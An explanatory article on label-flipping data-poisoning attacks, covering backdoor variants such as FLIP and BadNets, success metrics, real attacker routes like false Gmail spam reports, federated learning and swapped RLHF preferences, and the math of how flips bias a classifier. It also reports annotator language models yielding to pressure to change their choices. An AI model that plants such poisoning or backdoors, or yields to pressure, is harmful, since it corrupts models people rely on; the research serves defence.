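# Label-flipping attacks that push a classifier toward a chosen class, and how experiments simulate them

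## What is a label-flipping attack, and when is it a backdoor?

A label-flipping attack changes the labels on some of a machine learning model's training examples but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. For instance, a photograph of a dog might be labeled "cat". A model trained on enough of these examples will make mistakes, and an attacker who chooses the labels carefully can control which ones. The attack may make the model less accurate across all classes or biased toward a single class. It may also give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a mark chosen by the attacker.

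The victim is usually a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph $x$, it computes a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one, written $f(x)$. The model learns from a training set, a long list of inputs paired with labels. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the learning task as a search for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that give the smallest total loss over the training set. The loss measures how badly the model's probabilities fit a label. Its most common form is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded label. Suppose the model assigns a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The loss is about 0.1 if the recorded label is "dog" and about 3 if it is "cat",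 so a flipped label pushes training to change the parameters much more than a correct one does.

Each training iteration computes how the parameters should change to lower the loss on a batch of examples, then moves them slightly in that direction, without checking whether the labels are correct. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch. Training runs for many epochs, so a mislabeled example is used many times, normally with the same wrong label, though some experiments redraw the flips during training.

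Label flipping is a type of data poisoning, an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, limits the attacker to changing training labels. Elsewhere the document is looser and also describes an attacker who inserts new examples with wrong labels, which requires more access than relabelling. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses the strict sense, which is the relevant one here.

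### Four things an attacker can do with labels

CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset in research, is a convenient example. It contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, cats, trucks and deer. Researchers train on 50,000 of them, 5,000 per class, and test on the other 10,000.

An attacker who only wants a worse model can assign wrong labels at random, so that one dog is labeled a frog and another a ship, without favoring any particular class. NIST classifies attacks with this aim as availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, and notes that label flipping may need a large share of the training set to achieve it. How large depends on the task. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection* (2021), a classifier that separates real faces from fake ones lost only 0.07 in accuracy with 37.5% of its training labels flipped. Past 50% it did worse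 than guessing, as expected with two classes and mostly wrong labels. Choosing which labels to flip can help the attacker. Goldblum and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues (2011) with showing that well-chosen flips damage support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, even after training designed to resist them.

Suppose instead that the attacker wants the model to classify more inputs as "cat". He relabels some images from each of the nine other classes as "cat", so the wrong labels all push the model toward that class, which is called the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses the name All2One for a similar attack with triggers, in which inputs from every non-target class that carry the trigger are assigned to one target class. The attack described here has no trigger, and the attacker hopes to shift predictions on ordinary photographs.

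A narrower version changes labels from only one source class, such as relabeling dogs as cats while leaving trucks and frogs alone. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues studied this attack on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each malicious device changed every source-class label it held to the target class, and the damage fell mainly on the classes under attack. They call this targeted poisoning, but NIST uses that term for attacks that change predictions on a small number of inputs rather than a whole class.

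A label-flipping attack is a backdoor when the flipped labels teach the model to give the wrong class to images containing a trigger the attacker chose, while still classifying other images normally. For example, the model might call a dog a cat when the picture has a small black-and-white patch in each corner, but still recognise a dog without the patches. The attacker can change only labels, so no training image contains the trigger. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that the attack can still work, using an optimisation method called FLIP. Flipping 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training labels (2%) gave a 99.4% success rate on images with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points.

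Counting labels may not be enough to tell this attack from plain source-to-target flipping. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) generated a FLIP attack from dog to cat with 1,500 flips. Of these, 1,416 were applied to dogs, and 1,499 changed the label to "cat". Relabelling random dogs as cats would give nearly the same counts, but the two attacks differ in which dogs they relabel.

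### Three routes to a trigger

Most backdoors do not work through labels alone. In BadNets, the original attack from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. This is a dirty-label backdoor (Guo and colleagues say "corrupted-label"). Goldblum and colleagues explain that it works so readily because the patch is easy to learn and is all that connects the image to its label, as when a dog with a patch is labeled "cat". The model therefore comes to rely on the patch. The weakness for the attacker is that anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong.

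A clean-label backdoor avoids that by leaving the label correct. The attacker adds the patch to pictures of cats, which keep the label "cat", and hopes that the model will link the patch to the class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that a standard trigger on correctly labelled images is ineffective, because a model that can recognise the cat from its ears and whiskers is likely to ignore the patch. Its attack therefore makes the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) also leaves the labels unchanged, but its attack corrupts a larger fraction of the training samples.

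| Backdoor | What happens to the picture | What happens to the label | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Dog, trigger added | Dog becomes cat | Pictures and labels |
| Clean-label | Cat, trigger added, often distorted as well | Stays cat | Pictures |
| Label-only | Dog, untouched | Dog becomes cat | Labels |

A clean-label attacker can change training inputs but not their labels, while a label-only attacker can change only the labels. NIST's example of clean-label access is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools decide the labels. A defender who inspects every image for tampering might detect both attacks that add a trigger to the training data, but could not detect the label-only attack because it leaves the images unchanged.

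### Which of these is a backdoor?

In the main reference works, a backdoor depends on a particular pattern or change in the input, so a hidden bias toward a class does not qualify on its own, even if an attacker put it there and can use it later. NIST defines backdoor poisoning by the model's response to a particular pattern in the input. Goldblum and colleagues classify attacks by when the attacker needs access. They list label flipping among attacks on training only, whereas a backdoor also requires the attacker to alter inputs once the model is in use. Jha and colleagues reserve "backdoor" for attacks with a trigger and call the rest triggerless poisoning, which they say label changes alone can easily achieve.

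A label-flipping attack is harder to distinguish from a backdoor when the trigger occurs naturally. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes artificial backdoors, where the trigger is an added symbol, from semantic ones, where it is an existing cue such as a striped background of a specific colour. An attacker who relabelled every dog on a striped rug as "cat" would fit the semantic description fairly well. But the attack would also be close to what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, which targets all inputs that share certain features. NIST lists this under targeted poisoning, and for text and tabular data it works by label flipping.

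A cue can reasonably be called a trigger if the attacker can supply it at will. A striped rug works as a trigger if he can put one under any dog he likes. If he has to wait for owners who happen to have one, the model is only biased against a subgroup of dogs. From here on, "backdoor" always implies a trigger, and "triggerless flipping" means flipping labels to change predictions on ordinary inputs, whether at random, from all other classes toward one, or from one class to another.

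### Measuring the harm

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test examples, with correct labels, that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy}(f)=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D_{\text{test}}: f(x)=y\}}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

The attack success rate counts how often the attacker gets what he wants. Write $t$ for the target class, $D_{\text{att}}$ for the test inputs that he wants misclassified, and $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger. Then

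$$\text{attack success rate}(f)=\frac{\#\{x\in D_{\text{att}}: f(T(x))=t\}}{|D_{\text{att}}|}$$

Triggerless flipping leaves inputs unchanged, so $T(x)=x$. The set $D_{\text{att}}$ excludes images from the target class because a classifier should give them that label even without an attack. Guo and colleagues and *Low-ASR Backdoors* include every other class, while Dey and Islam include only the 1,000 test images of the source class. Success rates reported for the same trigger may therefore measure different things.

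Neither formula allows for the errors that a healthy model makes anyway. Some dogs look like cats. The clean-model floor is the attack success rate of a model $f_0$ that learned from correct labels, on the same inputs and with the same trigger:

$$\text{clean-model floor}=\text{attack success rate}(f_0)$$

Dey and Islam use the name "clean-label floor" for this quantity, which has nothing to do with clean-label backdoors.

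In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants a classifier to label dogs as cats, and the test set has 1,000 photographs, 100 per class.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Ordinary dogs called "cat" | Dogs with trigger called "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 92.0% | 6% | 6% |
| Triggerless flipping, dog to cat | 86.6% | 60% | 60% |
| Label-only backdoor | 91.0% | 6% | 97% |
| Broken model that always answers "cat" | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |

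The backdoored model would pass a test of clean accuracy alone, because it scores only one point below the healthy one. Someone who looked only at attack success would rank the broken model first, although no one would deploy it and the attacker would gain nothing. The 60% in the second row overstates the effect of the flips, because six of those hundred dogs would have been classified as cats without any attack, so the flips account for 54.

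In real experiments too, overall accuracy can hide the damage to a single class. When 40% of the participants in Tolpegin and colleagues' system relabelled their dogs as cats, overall accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, a drop that might be mistaken for normal variation between training runs. But recall for dogs, the share of test dogs that the model classified correctly, fell to zero. In a balanced test set with ten classes, misclassifying every example of one class lowers accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and with a hundred classes by at most one. Attack success here counts only dogs classified as cats, so a dog classified as a horse lowers recall without adding to attack success.

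The floor varies a great deal between pairs of classes and between models, so one paper's floor cannot be used for another's. Dey and Islam measured 0.1% from truck to deer and 6.1% from dog to cat. The unpoisoned model of Tolpegin and colleagues classified 200 test dogs (20%) as cats, but only 16 aeroplanes as birds. Most of the difference on dogs is probably because their model was much weaker than Dey and Islam's (78.3% clean accuracy against 92.57%), though Dey and Islam's images also had a trigger on them.

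A trigger can fool even a clean model, which raises the floor for attack success. Image triggers in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) reached success rates of up to 45.65% on a clean model, against up to 98.98% after poisoning. The problem is worse in text. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks whose trigger is a style of writing. On a standard sentiment dataset, rewriting sentences as poetry fooled a poisoned model 93.35% of the time and a clean model 79.45% of the time. BadNets fooled them 100% and 8.92% of the time. Poisoning therefore added about 14 points for the poetry trigger and 91 for BadNets, although the two attacks had similar success rates on poisoned models. The poetry trigger fooled the clean model so often partly because rewriting produced sentences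 unlike anything in the training data. In some cases, rewriting also changed the sentiment, so the model's answer was correct but was counted as an error.

Shen and colleagues propose measuring a backdoor's strength by the difference between the two rates. This is clearly better than the raw rate, but the difference shrinks when the floor is high. With a floor of 80%, even a perfect attack can add only 20 points. It is better to report both rates alongside clean accuracy.

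The flipped fraction measures the size of an attack as the share of labels that the attacker changed. It means little unless we know which labels the total includes. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, the 1,500 flipped labels are 3% of the training set, but the 1,416 that fell on dogs are 28% of all the dogs in it.

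## Who could flip training labels in practice?

The fraction of labels an attacker can flip depends on how he gets access to them. A worker paid to label photographs can change only the labels of those he receives, while someone who breaks into the label database could change any of them. Recorded attacks are rare, and the clearest example is spammers' repeated attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. For most other routes, the evidence is either laboratory demonstrations or arguments that an attack would be possible.

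### How NIST classifies the attacker

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current official classification, sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Label flipping belongs to the training stage, where it appears under both availability poisoning and targeted poisoning. NIST distinguishes six capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of test inputs, control of source code, access to the model's answers, and a "label limit", which concerns whether the attacker controls the labels of the examples he poisons. NIST lists no separate capability for an attacker who controls only labels. Such an attacker has partial control of the training data, and for a label-only backdoor he also needs control of test inputs.

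Simple label flipping is a black-box attack in this scheme because the attacker needs little or no knowledge of the system. Attacks that use optimisation to find the most damaging changes may need white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its training data.

NIST regards the clean-label attacker, who controls inputs but not labels, as realistic because the attacker may have no access to the labelling process. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that, for the comparisons used to train language models, the most realistic attacker is an annotator who can set labels but cannot change the texts. Both can be right, because a company that hires annotators supplies the texts itself and accepts only labels from them.

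### False reports from users

Many online services train the next version of a classifier on users' corrections, so a click on "not spam" becomes a label. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is a first-hand account, since Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team. The attacks he describes are triggerless flipping, with "spam" as the source class and "not spam" as the target class. He does not say how many false reports there were, what share of the training labels they made up, or whether any attempt worked.

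NIST describes the Gmail attacks differently, saying that attackers sent millions of emails to poison the filter around 2016. Sending an email does not label it, so Google's own account is better evidence of label flipping. The two accounts would be consistent if the spammers sent mail to accounts they controlled and reported it from there, but neither Google nor NIST says so.

The share of labels that spammers control depends mainly on how many accounts they hold. Bursztein recommends that services limit how much training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for example by capping the examples from each user. Attackers can get around a cap by buying accounts, which he says sellers routinely offer on black-market forums. Attackers can test whether the filter lets their own messages through, but they do not see the model or other people's reports. Their access continues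 as long as the service retrains on reports from their accounts.

False reports can also push harmless content toward the "abusive" class. Bursztein found a black-market post that discussed how to use Google's reporting systems against a competitor. He also describes a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in 2017 to lower its ranking, but he does not say that any classifier was trained on those ratings.

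In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. The attacker wrote spam filled with words from legitimate email, and these messages were correctly labeled as spam. The 1% figure therefore does not tell us how many labels an attacker would need to flip.

The VirusTotal case also involves inputs. VirusTotal is a service where people share suspicious files. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists the case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to AVID (2023), a vulnerability database that carries the ATLAS record, McAfee researchers found that someone had used a program called metame to create many variants of one ransomware file. Some variants would not run but still received the same ransomware family label.

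The attack is closer to the clean-label access that NIST describes for malware services than to label flipping, because the attacker chose the files but had no direct control of the labels. The result still resembles label flipping, since a broken, harmless file is labeled "ransomware". The distinction matters less in ATLAS, because MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as changing either the data or its labels.

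### Annotators and intruders

A crowd worker sees the examples he receives but usually not the rest of the dataset or the model. He keeps his access for as long as he has the job. Neither Kusaka and colleagues nor NIST estimates what share of labels a dishonest worker would control. If 200 workers each label an equal part of the dataset, one of them controls 0.5% of the labels, and ten working together control 5%.

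A majority vote makes this much harder. Suppose that three workers label each example, that a share $q$ of all workers collude, and that honest workers never make mistakes. The colluders then change the final label only when they hold at least two of the three votes, which happens for a share

$$3q^2(1-q)+q^3$$

of the examples. With 10% of the workers colluding, they flip 2.8% of the labels, and with 5% they flip 0.7%.

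A crowd worker can label every dog as a cat without special knowledge, but more efficient attacks require more information. Kusaka and colleagues reduce the number of flips by solving an optimisation problem over the whole labelled dataset, which a crowd worker would not normally have.

An insider with access to the labelling database, or an intruder who broke into it, could read every example and change any share of the labels, limited only by what an audit would notice. They could do this once or before each retraining. They might also get the model if the company stores it on the same systems. MITRE lists both break-ins and compromised suppliers as ways to poison data. NIST describes three real poisoning cases, involving Gmail, VirusTotal and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted through conversation in less than a day. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders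 sent them. None of the cases involves an intruder who changed stored labels, so an attack through the database is plausible but still conjecture.

### Models that supply labels

A developer can also use a language model as an annotator, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. An attacker who controls the annotator or teacher could influence every label it produces, which may include every label in the training set. The attacker doesn't need to see the developer's data, and has access for as long as the developer uses the model. If many developers use the same model, the attacker reaches all of them. Jha and colleagues designed softFLIP, a version of FLIP, for a malicious teacher.

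An attacker who can add text to an annotator model's conversation might be able to flip many of its labels without controlling the model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen language models to choose the better of two answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. When Wu named the choice correctly but pressured the model to change it, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu did not carry out a label-flipping attack, and the models, which include GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer recent.

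An accidental error in a shared source can spread widely. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contained a scoring bug that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. The corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of all examples.

### Participants in federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to the participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own examples and returns the changed parameters. The server combines them into a new shared model and starts the next round. Because the examples never leave the participants, the server cannot check their labels.

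A dishonest participant controls all of his own labels but nobody else's. He sees the shared model whenever he takes part, so he can choose new flips each round. If all participants had equal amounts of data, one dishonest hospital out of five would hold 20% of the labels, and one phone out of a thousand would hold 0.1%.

The share of dishonest participants can be much larger than the share of labels they flip. When 40% of the participants in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment relabelled their dogs as cats, they changed about 40% of the dog labels, but only about 4% of all labels if each participant had the ten classes in equal numbers. These attacks were simulated, and 40% of participants would be a lot for an attacker to recruit in a large network.

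Flipping labels may also understate what a dishonest participant can do, because they could send manipulated parameters, which NIST classes as model poisoning. Even these attacks usually need a large percentage of participants to reduce overall accuracy, and most backdoors fade unless the attackers take part regularly. Label flipping better represents a participant who can corrupt the data on a device but cannot change its training software.

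### Swapped preferences in reward models

Developers of chatbots also train on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a classifier of which answer people prefer. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it estimates the probability that people prefer $y$ to $z$ as

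$$P(y \text{ preferred to } z)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

In preference data, a label flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers without changing either text. "First answer" and "second answer" are arbitrary positions, so an attacker gains little by making one of them the target class. The attacker can instead favour a certain kind of answer, such as a long one, by flipping comparisons that a long answer lost. Besides hired annotators, *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) names fake or compromised user accounts as a way to submit such labels.

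Wu measured the damage from randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. He trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters while swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels, and repeated the training five times for the small model and three times for the large one. The reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved with 16.3% of the labels swapped for the small model and 32.6% for the large one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped. The small model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% swapped and fell to chance level only when half the labels were swapped.

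A smaller margin is not necessarily harmful. If every label has the same chance of being wrong, a well-trained model becomes less certain but can still rank the answers correctly. Wu's test of how well the reward models choose answers is therefore more informative than the margin. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, the corrupted reward model chose the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels judged the choice. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. At 50%, the choice was no better than a random one, as expected when the labels carry no information. More worryingly, the model trained on these labels still gave its choices higher scores as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the judge was a model, the test does not show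 directly what people would think of the answers.

The effect also depended on which labels Wu swapped. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that close decisions contribute most to what the reward model learns. Honest annotators probably also make more mistakes on close pairs, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accordingly models the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the answers and the relation between them. Uniformly random swaps may therefore simulate both honest error and attacks poorly.

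Annotators may not notice if someone else changes their choices. Wu recruited 50 people online and had them choose between pairs of answers. On 20% of trials, Wu then presented the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. They also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, barely more than chance, so comparing annotators with each other would be a weak test for dishonesty.

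An attacker with a particular goal needs fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues used an earlier attack, RLHFPoison, to make language models write longer answers. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Flipping 5% of the HH-RLHF labels, about 8,000 comparisons, made three models' answers 55% to 163% longer on average, although the largest figure is uncertain. On a smaller dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the increase was 25% to 44%.

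They then looked for a cheaper set of flips with the same effect. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $\zeta_i$ be the change that the attacker makes to the probability of its label. Two attacks produce the same reward model if they have the same total

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\phi_i$$

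When there are many more comparisons than features, many sets of flips add up to the same total, and the attacker can search for the smallest set. On HH-RLHF, this reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%. The answers still became 27% to 127% longer. The increase was smaller than before because real models do not meet the assumptions exactly.

The attacker may also be able to plan without seeing the model during training. Let $m$ be the margin by which a model favours the recorded winner of a comparison. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the training step, is $-\sigma(-m)\nabla m$ with the original label and $\sigma(m)\nabla m$ after a flip. Since $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, flipping the label adds $\nabla m$ to the gradient. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this to choose flips for a simplified form of DPO in which $\nabla m$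 stays the same throughout training. In an ordinary neural network, $\nabla m$ changes as the parameters change, so a plan made in advance is less exact.

Software that handles the data could flip preferences too. Entezami and Naseh (2025) demonstrate this in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* with a tampered training tool that searches the user's dataset for comparisons involving hate speech and reverses some or all of them. Reversing all the hate-speech comparisons lowered accuracy from 65.74% to 59.08% for one reward model and from 66.65% to 63.36% for another. Reversing a quarter of them lowered it by 2.1 and 1.0 points. Such a tool has access to all the data and the model, and it can flip labels every time someone uses it.

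### Which simulation fits which attacker?

Most of these attackers change a label before training and leave it changed. Experimenters simulate them with fixed flips, which they draw once at the start. Redrawn flips, which change at each iteration or epoch, simulate an attacker who can interfere during training. Adaptive flips simulate an attacker who sees the current model at each round and chooses which labels to change.

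| Route | Evidence | Closest simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Demonstrations of the effect; share of labels conjectural | Fixed flips on a random subset as large as the worker's share, after any majority vote |
| Insider or intruder | Conjecture | Fixed flips anywhere in the training set, chosen by optimisation |
| False "not spam" reports | Recorded at Gmail; effect unknown | Flips from spam to "not spam" in each new batch of data, followed by retraining; adaptive if spammers respond to the filter |
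| Files sent to a malware service | Recorded at VirusTotal | Added files with misleading labels, which is not label flipping in the strict sense |
| Teacher or annotator model | Demonstrations | Labels from a manipulated model for the whole training set |
| Federated participant | Demonstrations | Flips in the data of a chosen share of participants, either fixed or adaptive |
| Dishonest preference annotator | Demonstrations | Fixed swaps of preferred and rejected answers, chosen to favour one kind of answer |
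| Tampered training tool | Demonstration | Fixed flips on one topic, or redrawn flips if the tool changes labels during training |

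## Why do flips toward one class bias the classifier?

A flipped label makes training raise the model's score for the target class and lower its score for the true class. Correct labels on similar inputs have the opposite effect. An ideal learner changes its prediction only where the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones, so we can calculate the effect of a given number of flips. Real networks deviate from this calculation, and flips sometimes bias them more than it predicts.

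### The effect of one flipped label

A classifier gives every class $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

If the recorded label is $y$ and the loss is $-\log p_y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbf 1[j=y]$$

The last term is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other class, so the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of the recorded class and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to that class's current probability.

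The classifier gives the earlier photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". The table shows the push on each score, in multiples of the step size.

| Class | Probability | Push if the label is "dog" | Push if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Cat | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.95 |
| Other eight, in total | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The flip lowers the push for "dog" by 1, raises it for "cat" by 1, and doesn't change it for the other classes, whatever the model predicted.

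The push also reaches photographs that the attacker never touched. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, write out the gradient for softmax regression, where the score is $z_j=w_j\cdot x$ and $w_j$ is a list of weights for class $j$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,(\mathbf 1[j=y]-p_j)\,x$$

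The score for class $j$ on another photograph $x'$ therefore changes by $\eta(\mathbf 1[j=y]-p_j)\,x\cdot x'$. The product $x\cdot x'$ is large when the two photographs have similar features, so a dog labelled "cat" raises the cat score most for other dogs that look like it. The last layer of a deep network works the same way, except that $x$ is the features extracted by the earlier layers.

Now suppose the training set contains ten almost identical dogs, three of them labelled "cat", and the model gives all ten the same cat probability $c$. The three flipped labels each push the cat score up by $1-c$, and the seven correct ones each push it down by $c$. The pushes cancel when $3(1-c)=7c$, which gives $c=0.3$, the proportion of wrong labels. At this probability, the model still predicts "dog".

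### What an ideal learner would predict

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the same balance holds for every input. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that this loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true label frequencies. A network trained on flipped labels without correction therefore learns to predict them.

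Let $P(k|x)$ be the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. It can lie between 0 and 1 because some photographs are ambiguous. Suppose that the attacker chooses examples at random within each class and changes a label from $k$ to $j$ with probability $T_{kj}$. This is class-conditional label noise, in which the wrong label depends on the true class but on nothing else about the input. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, call it the standard assumption in the literature. The ideal learner then arrives at the probabilities

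$$\tilde P(j|x)=\sum_k T_{kj}\,P(k|x)$$

If the attacker flips each non-target label to the target class $t$ with probability $p$, the target keeps all its own labels and gains a share $p$ of everyone else's:

$$\tilde P(t|x)=P(t|x)+p\,\big(1-P(t|x)\big)=(1-p)\,P(t|x)+p$$

Every other class $k$ only loses labels:

$$\tilde P(k|x)=(1-p)\,P(k|x)$$

All the other classes shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The prediction can change only to $t$, and it does so where $(1-p)P(k|x)<(1-p)P(t|x)+p$, or

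$$P(k|x)-P(t|x)<\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $k$ is the class that would otherwise have won. The left side is the margin, the lead of the winning class over the target. With $p=10\%$, the attack moves inputs with a margin below 0.11. At 20% the limit is 0.25, at one third it is 0.5, and at 50% it reaches 1, so that even a completely unambiguous input is tied with the target.

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, proves an equivalent result for two classes. Class-conditional flips leave the ranking of inputs unchanged and only move the threshold at which the ideal classifier switches classes. If the attacker flips 20% of the non-target labels, the paper's formula lowers the threshold for the target from 0.5 to $(0.5-0.2)/(1-0.2)=0.375$. An input at that threshold has probability 0.625 for the non-target class and 0.375 for the target, a margin of 0.25, which agrees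 with the rule above.

An attack on a single source class $s$ works differently. If the attacker flips a share $q$ of its labels to $t$, the source keeps $(1-q)P(s|x)$ and the target rises to $P(t|x)+qP(s|x)$. The source loses to the target where

$$(1-2q)\,P(s|x)<P(t|x)$$

A dog with probability 0.6 of being a dog and 0.4 of being a cat is classified as a cat once $q$ exceeds 16.7%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the classification doesn't change until $q$ exceeds 44.4%. At $q=50\%$ the left side is zero, so every dog with a nonzero cat probability is classified as a cat, and a dog with a cat probability of zero is tied between the two classes.

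Flipping dog labels to cat can also cause errors other than classifying dogs as cats. With $q=30\%$, a photograph that is 50% dog, 40% horse and 10% cat ends up at 35% dog, 40% horse and 25% cat, so the model predicts "horse". Predictions can also change for photographs from other classes that look partly like dogs. At $q=50\%$, the model predicts "cat" for a photograph that is 40% horse, 35% dog and 25% cat, because half of the dog probability moves to cat.

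### The same budget, spread out or concentrated

Suppose that an attacker can flip 2,500 labels in a training set with ten classes of 5,000 images each, as in CIFAR-10. This is 5% of the training set. If he spreads the flips over the nine non-target classes, he changes about 278 labels in each, so

$$p=\frac{2500}{45000}\approx5.6\%,\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}\approx0.059$$

Only inputs with a margin below about 0.06 change class. If the attacker instead uses all 2500 flips on dogs, $q=2500/5000=50\%$, which is the tie point for the entire class.

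In both cases the number of "cat" labels rises from 5,000 to 7,500, and the average cat probability rises from 10% to 15%. The spread attack raises the cat probability of every clear non-cat by about 5.6 percentage points, which is rarely enough to change a prediction. The concentrated attack raises it by 50 points for clear dogs and doesn't change it for clear trucks. The table shows the effect on four hypothetical photographs, the last two of which have zero probability of being a dog.

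| Photograph | True class against cat, correct labels | Flips spread over nine classes | Flips on dogs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.98 to 0.01 | 0.93 to 0.07: dog | 0.49 to 0.50: cat |
| Dog that resembles a cat | 0.52 to 0.47 | 0.49 to 0.50: cat | 0.26 to 0.73: cat |
| Clear truck | 0.98 to 0.01 | 0.93 to 0.07: truck | 0.98 to 0.01: truck |
| Horse that resembles a cat | 0.50 to 0.46 | 0.47 to 0.49: cat | 0.50 to 0.46: horse |

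The attacker would need 22,500 flips, or 45% of the training set, to bring all nine classes to the tie point. If he cares about only one class, he needs far fewer flips by concentrating them on it, but he gains at most the images in that class, a ninth of all non-target images.

With 2,400 flips on dogs rather than 2,500, $q$ is 48% and the clear dog in the table is still classified as a dog, by 0.51 to 0.48. An ideal learner would thus show little harm on clear images through most of the attacker's flips, then misclassify nearly all of them after the last few.

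### Why random flips do less

If the attacker replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels with a wrong class chosen at random, each of the ten classes ends up with

$$\tilde P(k|x)=\Big(1-\frac{10\,\varepsilon}{9}\Big)P(k|x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{9}$$

When flips are scattered evenly across the classes, every class's probability shrinks by the same factor and gains the same constant, so the order of the classes does not change until $\varepsilon$ reaches 90%. If the attacker scattered his 2,500 flips this way, an ideal learner's predictions would not change. Flips toward one class add a constant only to the target's probability, which produces the bias.

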